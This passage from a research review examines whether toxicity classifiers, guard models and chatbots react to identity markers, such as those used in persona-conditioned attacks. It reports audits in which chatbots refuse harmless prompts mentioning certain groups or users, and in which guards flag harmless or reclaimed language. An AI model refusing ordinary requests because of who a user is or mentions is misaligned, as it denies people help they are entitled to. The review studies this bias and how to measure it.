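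Neither *Safety Mirage* nor *The Autonomy Tax* shows that classifiers learn demographic shortcuts. Both mainly concern models that refuse requests rather than classifiers that label them, and neither varied the writer's identity. Their cues were a handful of fixed words, while personas supply many different details. Cue words like "override" and "bypass" also have at least some connection with attacks, whereas being a mother has none. Before safety training starts, a language model has probably learned many associations with mothers or immigrants, but few with a cue word like "share". Those associations could strengthen or weaken the effect of a link in the training data.

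## What did earlier toxicity classifiers learn from skewed mentions of identity?

By 2017, researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had noticed that their toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data and reduced it by adding a few thousand harmless texts. Their experiment is the closest precedent for the question about persona-conditioned data, because the classifiers they compared differed only in their training data.

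### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

The data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Other terms were less skewed. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% overall, "black" in 0.7% and 0.6%, and "feminist" was equally common in both.

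About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, "gay" appeared in roughly 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones. Harmless comments outnumbered toxic ones by more than nine to one, so a toxic comment was about 13 times as likely as a harmless one to contain "gay", even though four in ten comments with the word were harmless. That likelihood ratio is higher than the persona marker's 10 in the worked example. The ratio was about 2 for "Muslim" and 1.2 for "black".

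Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which can take some account of the words around a term, so it could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description. They think it didn't because the data had too few harmless uses of identity terms for training to penalise the mistake.

To measure the problem, they wrote sentence templates and filled them with different identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "I hate all ___". Another toxic template, in which the speaker states an identity and then insults the reader, resembles a persona attack because the identity has nothing to do with the harm.

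All the terms went into the same templates, so a difference in error rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. The researchers calculated the false positive rate for each term, took its distance from the overall rate, and added up the distances:

false positive gap = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPRₜ is the rate for term t. If the overall rate is 10% and two terms have rates of 30% and 5%, those terms contribute 0.20 and 0.05. The same sum for false negatives shows whether the classifier misses more toxic sentences with some terms than with others. Later researchers devised other measures, partly because these sums depend on the chosen threshold. The sums also can't detect a classifier that wrongly flags sentences about every group equally often.

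### Adding harmless mentions

To correct the skew, Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to make its ratio of toxic to harmless text match that of the whole data set. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length. In total they added 4,620 passages, equivalent to less than 4% of the original data.

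They then trained three versions of the classifier ten times each and compared them: the original, one trained on the extra passages, and a control trained on 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. In the table, ranking accuracy (usually called AUC) is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

| Result compared with the original classifier | Random passages added | Harmless mentions added |
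|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 5% larger | 29% smaller |
| False negative gap | 0.5% larger | 16% smaller |
| Ranking accuracy on ordinary comments (originally 0.960) | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The control showed that neither extra text nor encyclopaedic text in general reduced the gaps, so the harmless mentions of identity must have made the difference. Changing the mix of training data was enough to change the errors on harmless statements about identity, but about 70% of the false positive gap remained.

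Dixon and colleagues weakened an existing skew by adding harmless mentions of identity, whereas persona attacks would create a skew by adding harmful ones. If harmless mentions lower the toxicity scores of harmless sentences, harmful mentions should raise them, but Dixon and colleagues didn't test this by training a classifier on extra toxic mentions.

### Dialect and unreliable labels

Identity terms are easy to list and count, but two studies from 2019 found that classifiers also penalised a dialect, which is harder to search for and reveals more about the writer than about the target.

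In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on geolocated tweets and US census data. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

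"Wrongly" here means that the classifier disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels, but Sap and colleagues doubted those labels too. They asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. When the workers saw only the text, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the workers were also told the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. The training data therefore probably included some harmless tweets labelled as toxic. If so, the actual false positive rates for African American English may be even higher than reported, because flagging a mislabelled tweet counts as correct.

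Toxicity labels also depend on who assigns them. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

The other 2019 study, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-counting classifiers on five Twitter data sets. It then ran them on tweets by users whose language the same kind of dialect model had linked to Black or white Americans. The most lopsided classifier labelled about 17% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. These tweets had no human labels, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how often the two groups wrote something offensive. When the researchers compared only tweets containing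 the same offensive keyword, the gaps usually shrank but often persisted, and a few reversed.

Davidson and colleagues also found skew in how tweets were collected, separate from how they were labeled. The tweets in one data set came from a search for terms in a hate-speech dictionary. Some of those terms were common in African American English, so the search picked up too many tweets in that dialect. Keeping only the persona attacks that succeed could skew red-team data in a similar way.

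### Why automated fixes struggled with dialect

By 2021, researchers had several general methods for stopping classifiers from learning shortcuts. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried them on the larger of Sap's two collections. After removing spam, they had 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 harmless ones. Their classifier was RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model much closer to a modern guard than Dixon's network.

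One method, debiased training, pairs the main classifier with a small model whose only input is the suspect cue, such as the number of swear words. The small model accounts for whatever the cue predicts, so training puts less pressure on the main classifier to learn it. The developer discards the small model after training. The other methods filter the data, for example by keeping only the hardest third of the tweets, meaning those for which a model had low confidence in the correct label throughout training.

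The table shows the false positive rates for harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, contain swear words, or are in African American English. A dash marks a combination that Zhou and colleagues did not report.

| Training method | Identity mentions | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Debiased training against swear words | 14.0% | 43.7% | – |
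| Debiased training against dialect | – | – | 16.1% |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| Easiest third | 5.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% |
| Some dialect tweets relabelled | – | – | 12.7% |

Debiased training cut errors on swear words by about a third, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7% and errors on identity mentions rose. The method could not target identity mentions alone, because only 4.4% of the training tweets contained one and a model given only those mentions was too inaccurate for the method to work. Training on the hardest third of the training data reduced errors on identity mentions with no loss of overall accuracy.

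The classifier trained on the easiest third of the tweets made the fewest errors on harmless identity mentions, even though identity mentions correlated more strongly with the toxic label in those tweets than in the full data (0.08 rather than 0.04). Zhou and colleagues concluded that weakening an association in the data may not remove it from the classifier.

Dialect bias was harder to reduce. The best filter lowered the false positive rate only from 16.8% to 13.7%, and that gain did not carry over to another set of tweets, whose authors had reported their race. In that set, the standard classifier flagged African American authors 1.74 times as often as white authors, and the one trained on the hardest third flagged them 1.84 times as often.

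One likely reason is that dialect had a much stronger correlation with the toxic label (0.41) than identity mentions did. Another is that many labels were probably wrong. Shortcut-removal methods are meant for cases where the labels are right but the classifier predicts them from the wrong features. If raters marked harmless tweets as toxic because of the dialect they were written in, a classifier that learns the labels perfectly will learn the bias too.

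Zhou and colleagues tested this by correcting labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English, and changed the label to harmless when a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%. The classifier trained on the new labels had the lowest false positive rate on the dialect, and the ratio between African American and white authors fell to 1.53. The researchers warned against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and could introduce toxic language of its own.

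The relabelling experiment is a second causal precedent, and unlike Dixon's, it concerns the speaker's identity. It also suggests a limit to balancing persona data. If a developer labels every persona attack harmful, including the stay-at-home mom's ordinary political request, adding harmless prompts from other mothers won't correct the wrong labels.

### What carries over to present systems

Jigsaw's classifier became Perspective API, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. The service will run until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its errors may persist in language models trained on text it filtered. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 29 papers in which developers had used it to filter such training text. They argue that the filter removes too much African American English and LGBTQ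 content because it flags both too often. A guard built on one of these language models would start from training data with fewer harmless examples from those groups.

Smaller classifiers trained on human comments still make more errors when a comment mentions an identity group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on 160,000 news comments. Its overall error rate was 5.35%. Compared with comments mentioning no group, the rate was 20 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people and about 17 points higher for those mentioning Black or gay people. Giving more weight to rare combinations of group and label helped the classifier give harmless mentions lower scores than toxic comments. But the classifier also became very confident in a few mistakes, scoring 4.3% of harmless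 comments about gay people above 0.99, where it had scored none that high before.

Dialect bias also appears in newer kinds of model, including the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4% less accurately, on average, for text in African American Language than for text in white mainstream English.

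Large language models instructed to classify text seem to do better, at least on explicit identity terms. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them on harmless and hateful sentences about seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, seemed biased at first because it flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical apart from the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the original false positives contained reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups.

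However, Wang and Song used off-the-shelf models and did not fine-tune them on skewed harm data. Their result suggests that a modern language model may start with little of this bias, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on such data wouldn't introduce it. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned defences refused harmless text that contained trigger words. They explain this in much the same way as Dixon and colleagues did. If the training data has no harmless examples that resemble attacks, training never penalises the model for rejecting such text. Larger models alone are therefore unlikely to make the old findings irrelevant.

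Some developers now build the remedy into their data from the start. The training pool for *HaloGuard 1.0* contains 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts. Each twin keeps the harmful prompt's topic and, where possible, its vocabulary, but gives the request a legitimate purpose. ToxiGen, a machine-written data set, applies a similar idea to statements about minority groups.

The precedent is also weaker because people wrote the comments and tweets in these studies, each in their own way. A language model writing thousands of persona attacks may introduce its characters with the same few phrases, which could make the markers easier to learn.

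As Davidson and colleagues point out, the Wikipedia classifier learned from comments that used "gay" as an insult. The word was therefore part of what made those comments toxic, whereas a persona's motherhood adds nothing to the harm in a request. Still, the high score for "I am a gay man" shows that a link learned from insults can spread to people describing themselves. The identity markers in persona attacks are already in the first person, so a classifier could learn to link self-descriptions with harm directly.

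## Do current guard models and chatbots react to identity alone?

Some guard models and chatbots do react to identity alone, but usually less than their raw error rates suggest. A high false positive rate for one group doesn't prove that the group's name caused the errors, and only some audits test this by changing just the identity in a text. Most audits also concern the identity of the target, while the evidence on speaker identity is thinner and comes mostly from chatbots rather than guard models.

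### Flags and refusals

Classifier bias means that a classifier's errors or scores differ between groups when the texts are otherwise comparable. Refusal bias is the same kind of difference in how often a chatbot declines to help.

A chatbot's refusals don't always match a guard model's flags, because a chatbot may refuse for reasons other than harm. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gives examples, such as a chatbot replying that it is an AI without personal opinions or that it needs more context. A guard's flag also doesn't always lead to a refusal.

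Outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial chatbot refused because of its training, a separate filter, or both. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They sent Wikipedia text to OpenAI's moderation classifier and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the same text. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. The text covered subjects such as gun policy and religion, so the results provide little evidence about reactions to identity, but the same design would work for studying them.

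### Classifiers and text about a group

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran the largest audit of commercial classifiers, *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to five services, using four collections of hateful and harmless text. Google's service wrongly flagged harmless text most often. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

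The researchers also took sentences that named a marginalised group, replaced that group's name with a dominant group's, and compared the scores. They used 25,738 pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of human-written posts. Most marginalised groups scored higher than the dominant ones, though many of the differences were small. But the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. In most samples, terms for Latino people scored lower than terms for white people.

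The swap test results did not always match the error rates. The researchers expected a large effect for Muslims because of Google's false positives, but the swap test didn't show one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam", rather than the word "Muslim", may have caused the errors.

Hartmann and colleagues checked 928 false positives by hand to see what had caused them. They used SHAP, which hides words in turn to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. The last column of the table gives the share of these errors in which the sentence was neutral and only the group's name pushed the score towards "hateful".

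| Service | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged | Harmless HateXplain texts flagged | Checked errors due to the group's name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 76.8% | 18% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 61.2% | 27% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 42.3% | 6% |

The services react to identity alone, but that explains at most about a quarter of the errors the researchers checked. Many of the others involved slurs, factual descriptions of discrimination or replies to hateful comments. Classifying the errors took some judgement, and the two coders agreed only moderately well.

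Slurs seem to matter even more on Twitch, a live-streaming site whose AutoMod tool screens chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments, and it caught only 22% of the hateful ones at its strictest setting. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them.

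They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used about 20 sensitive terms in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. This is poor evidence that AutoMod reacts to identity itself. It let through 98% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, which also mention minority groups, so naming a group was apparently not enough to trigger it.

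Neither audit tested the guard models that developers now put around chatbots, apart from OpenAI's classifier. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested three open guard models (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), a newer OpenAI classifier, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API. Their test set contained 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it to express pride or friendship.

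WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur, and nearly every insult, as a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 put both kinds of post largely in the same category, hate. No system agreed well with the community's judgements. Their Cohen's kappa scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all scored below zero for the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

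These results make the guards look worse than they are. WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to a chatbot, not free-standing posts, and Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful request" label as "insult". The researchers also told the annotators, but not WildGuard, to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. Most importantly, a slur is not a neutral identity marker, so a guard that flags every slur may still treat "I'm a single mother" as harmless.

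A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a classifier. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They first asked each model to imagine who had written a harmless comment and in what situation. When a model had wrongly flagged the comment, its imagined scenario was more likely to involve politics, but the link with race was weak. An imagined scenario may not show why the model flagged a comment, so the researchers added a more direct test.

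They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying it came from a discussion of some topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, one about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.60 for Llama. Mentioning Republicans raised it by 0.16, 1.16 and 1.06 points respectively, and mentioning Democrats raised it by at most 0.38. These effects are real but small, and they did not test introductions about race or gender.

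### Chatbots and text about a group

Chatbots also refuse harmless text at different rates depending on which group it mentions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available chatbots on prompts that included about 125,000 harmless ones from ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of these harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. In one example, the writer expressed pride in being Jewish, and the older Llama-3-8B replied that it could not produce a response that might seem discriminatory.

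That example resembles "I am a gay man", but the group averages are harder to interpret because Al Hasan and Biswas did not swap identities. The harmless prompts about Jewish people may have sounded more hostile, or discussed prejudice more often, than the others. Results from another test set, BOLD, suggest that the surrounding text matters a lot. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts from Wikipedia, most about race or gender.

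| Chatbot | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | BOLD prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 2.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 0.53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.47% | 2.34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.64% | 0.00% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.53% of the BOLD prompts, which suggests that mentioning a group isn't enough to trigger a refusal. A group's name more likely matters when something else in the text already looks risky. But BOLD has only 80 prompts about religion, so it can't rule out a strong reaction to Jewish people in particular.

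These refusal rates depend little on which model classifies the replies. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models from different companies, and Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 8.61% according to one classifier and 8.71% according to the other.

### Missing harm against some groups

A system can also discriminate by failing to refuse harmful requests that target certain groups. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay on why members of some group don't deserve good jobs. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

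Across the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexicans, Jews or transgender people, and least common for Americans, Canadians, the French, Taoists, and men and women in general. Gender made no significant difference with GPT-4o, but every other combination of model and attribute showed a bias. Since only the group's name changed, this is good evidence that the models reacted to identity itself.

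Every request here was harmful, so the chatbots were right to refuse those about the better-protected groups and wrong to write the essay about the French. But the same tendency could hurt the protected groups when requests are harmless. Jewish people were among the targets for whom these chatbots refused most harmful requests, and also the group for which Llama-3.1-8B refused the most harmless prompts. Some models may be quicker to refuse anything that mentions Jewish people, which would explain both results. This is only a possibility, because the two audits used different prompts and different sizes of Llama.

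Chatbots may also differ in which groups they protect. Liu and colleagues found that refusal rates in the four Chinese models they tested varied with the group a prompt targeted, and that the pattern differed between models and prompt wordings. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that chatbots protect disabled people less, but their figures give this limited support. The clearest case is Airavata, an Indian model that complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.58% to 5.66% for other groups. But Llama-3.1-8B complied more often when the target was women (0.20%) or Jewish people (0.19%) than people with mental disabilities (0.06%).

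The main weakness of classifiers is missing hateful text that has no obviously hateful words. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective API flagged almost no harmless ToxiGen statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9%. The researchers think the services rely too heavily on the names of groups, which would explain why a neutral sentence with the word "gay" gets a high toxicity score and an insult that only alludes to gay people gets a low one.

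Guard models may also miss stereotypes because their written policies don't forbid them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 and other models on a benchmark of 46,781 texts from twelve data sets. They concluded that guard models fail to detect subtle social bias. But their benchmark counts a sentence as biased if it merely assumes that a certain job belongs to men. A guard's policy may not forbid that, so some of the misses may not reflect anything the guard learned about a group.

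### When the user belongs to the group

The audits most relevant to persona-conditioned attacks vary the user. In the best-known one, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They had ChatGPT write short introductions for invented users, with five users for each age group, gender, ethnicity or political side. Each conversation began with an introduction, followed by a sensitive request. They sent more than 225,000 requests in total.

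GPT-3.5's refusal rates differed widely by users' politics. It refused right-leaning requests, such as one for an argument against gun control, 76% of the time for liberal users and 44% for conservatives. For left-leaning requests, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. The rates are high overall because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not others.

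GPT-3.5 also seemed to guess politics from demographics. To measure this, Li and colleagues recorded which requests it refused for each user, then compared that pattern with the patterns for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

guardrail conservatism = average of (correlation with conservatives' refusals − correlation with liberals' refusals)

A positive value means that GPT-3.5 treated the group more like conservatives. By this measure, it treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, and white users as more conservative than Black ones. It also tended to treat an invented fan of an American football team as more conservative when the team's real fans were more Republican (a correlation of 0.42).

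GPT-3.5 refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often from women than from men, from younger users than from older ones, and from Asian-American users than from other ethnic groups. I would trust these gaps less than the political ones. Refusals of restricted information also differed significantly between two sets of Black users and between two sets of white users, while refusals of political requests did not. Each group had only five users, so a quirk in a few biographies could look like a demographic effect.

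The introductions also differed in how openly they stated identity. ChatGPT wrote phrases like "as a woman" for female users but nothing equivalent for male users, so the gender gap might partly reflect a reaction to any explicit mention of gender. Adding an introduction did not change the overall refusal rate, although it made the refusals less formulaic. In the 2026 agent study described earlier, however, adding a biography made Claude Haiku 4.5 refuse harmless tasks more often.

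Other recent studies assign the persona to the model instead of the user. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did this with 16 openly available models, 15 personas and three classification tasks, none of which called for a refusal. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, the models refused 14.68% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 87.36% for Llama2-13B to 0% for Qwen2.5-32B, so the choice of model mattered far more than the persona.

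Some personas still led to more refusals than others. Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, models refused 14.67% of the time when given a Black persona, 12.34% with a white persona and 4.24% with an able-bodied persona. The similar rates for Black and white personas suggest that the models reacted mostly to any mention of race. Persona effects nearly vanished in the newer Llama and Qwen models but grew in Gemma 2. For Gemma2-9B, adding a persona raised refusals on the offensiveness task by 13 percentage points, from almost zero. Open-ended instructions produced more refusals than strict ones. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

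A sensitive subject can magnify the differences. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested several models by having them answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 different personas. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused, for about 8% to 10% of personas in each run. Across three runs, it refused at least once for 75.0% of personas whose race was listed as "Other", but for only 8.1% of white personas. It also refused more often for young, religious and less educated personas. Some refusals included the statement that the request involved a minor, which may partly justify the difference by age but not the one by race.

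These speaker-identity results all come from chatbots. None of the guard audits above swapped the speaker's identity in a request like the single mother's question about cleaning products. The closest is Chance and Chang's test, where the meaning of a slur depends on who is writing. The PersonaHate paper, discussed later with the training experiments, also gives Llama Guard 3's scores by group.

### Why an audit can't find the cause

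An audit can show that a finished system treats two groups differently, but not why. The difference could come from pretraining, biased labels, red-team data, or a written policy that mentions certain groups or words and not others.

Companies rarely publish enough to separate these explanations. Of the five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, only Amazon's disclosed even what type of model it used. The researchers suspect that most training sentences with the word "gay" were labelled hateful, but they could not check the services' training data. Their suspicion is plausible because in HateXplain, a public dataset, 85% of the sentences that used one of their neutral terms for a marginalised group were labelled hate speech.

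Al Hasan and Biswas also favour an explanation based on safety training data, though they acknowledge that behaviour alone can't confirm it. They argue partly that models from the same company behave alike, even across versions, but their results are less consistent than that. Llama-3-8B refused about twice as many harmless ToxiGen prompts as its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, and almost nine times as many as Llama-3.3-70B. Wang and colleagues name two possible causes, skewed topics in pretraining and safety training that penalises some themes too heavily, but they tested neither.

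Policy wording is the easiest cause to test from outside, because some guards read their policy as part of the prompt. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for insults. The change made ShieldGemma more lenient in general but no better at telling the two apart. Chance and Chang could not run this test on WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 because they could not change those guards' policies through the prompt.

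Commercial systems can also change without notice. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rise substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Two sound audits a month apart could therefore produce different results, and neither would show whether new training data or a new rule was responsible.

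WildGuard is a partial exception because its training data is public. Khorramrouz and Levy, who adapted their templates from that data, report that 87% is synthetic, 11% comes from real chatbot conversations and 2% was written by annotators. Anyone can count how often an identity marker appears with each label, but even a clear imbalance would not prove that the data caused a biased verdict unless someone also retrained the guard without that imbalance.

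## How can a demographic shortcut be measured?

Researchers can look for a demographic shortcut in three main ways. The weakest test compares false positive rates between groups. An identity swap is stronger because it changes the identity but not the request. The strongest test is to change the suspected feature in the training data and retrain the classifier, since only retraining can trace a difference back to that data.

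### Comparing groups

To compare false positive rates, an evaluator must know which group each harmless text belongs to. That is easy with invented personas, but with real users the evaluator often has to guess from clues such as location or dialect. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, warn that weak clues can make bias look larger or smaller than it is.

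False positive rates also depend on the threshold, so a classifier could have similar rates for two groups at a threshold of 0.5 and very different rates at 0.3. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed measures that need no threshold. These measures are based on AUC, which is how often a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one, but they specify which group each text comes from.

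The table shows their results for template sentences containing the word "homosexual". They tested an early version of Perspective API's classifier and a later one that Jigsaw had built using Dixon and colleagues' method of adding harmless mentions of identity to the training data.

| Measure | Toxic sentences | Harmless sentences | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word | 0.98 | 1.00 |
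| BPSN AUC | Without the word | With the word | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BNSP AUC | With the word | Without the word | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic and "background" means everything outside the group. A low BPSN value suggests false positives for the group, and a low BNSP value suggests false negatives. The early classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences containing "homosexual" very well, but it usually scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups, so no single threshold could have worked well for both.

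These ranking measures can miss smaller shifts. All three were 1.00 for "black" in the later version, but another of Borkan and colleagues' measures implies that harmless sentences with "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences about 82% of the time. If an operator chose a strict threshold, that shift could cause false positives.

Template sentences can also make a classifier look better than it is. On real online comments, the ranking values were lower and varied more between groups than on the templates, and the later version improved mainly on short comments. A persona test made only from sentences like "I am a single mother" might be too easy in the same way.

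But the cause of a gap is harder to identify with real comments. In Borkan and colleagues' collection, 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The harmless comments about gay people may therefore have come from more heated discussions, which could raise their scores regardless of what the classifier had learned about the word "gay".

### Swapping identities

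An identity swap avoids this problem by keeping the rest of the text the same. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a striking example. Their toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. They summarised such differences with a measure called the counterfactual gap:

counterfactual gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

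Here f(x) is the score of the original text and f(x′) is the score of a swapped version. The average covers each text's swaps, and then all the texts. On short, harmless comments from an internet forum, the classifier had a gap of 0.140.

The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes after the swap. A classifier can look very different by flip rate than by counterfactual gap, as in this invented example with five harmless requests and a threshold of 0.5.

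| Request | Score with "I'm a single mother" | Score with "I'm a single father" | Change in score | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products should I never mix? | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Can I take two cold medicines together? | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Yes |
| How do I get a refund on a train ticket? | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | No |
| How do I mend a puncture? | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No |
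| What can I put in a packed lunch? | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | No |

The guard would flag two of the mother's five questions and none of the father's, a flip rate of 40%, even though the counterfactual gap is only 0.03.

A guard can also have a large gap without any label changing. For example, a guard that scored every request at 0.40 for the mother and 0.10 for the father would have a gap of 0.30 but give both the same labels. If the operator then lowered the threshold to 0.3, all five labels would differ between the two parents.

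Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a real gender effect that barely showed up in the flip rate, the share of answers that change. They asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for ordinary rewording.

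Neither the gap nor the flip rate shows which group is treated worse. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had language models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, then swapped the patients' genders. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but almost evenly in both directions, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version. A test for demographic shortcuts should therefore also report the average change with its plus or minus sign, which would show whether "single mother" tends to score higher than "single father".

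Swaps and group comparisons can also give different results. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings matched hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, even though its answers to the swapped cases favoured men. Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen when two groups appear in different kinds of text. A classifier can then be right about every text in the data and still fail when one group's name appears in the other group's usual context.

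### Comparing swaps with ordinary rewording

A guard may change its label after any edit, even one unrelated to identity. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model answer prompts from ToxiGen and then reword its answers. They gave the original and reworded answers to six guard models: a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. The table shows how often at least one rewording changed an answer's label.

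| Guard's verdict on the original answer | Answers whose label changed, lowest to highest guard |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe | 0.06% to 0.80% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |

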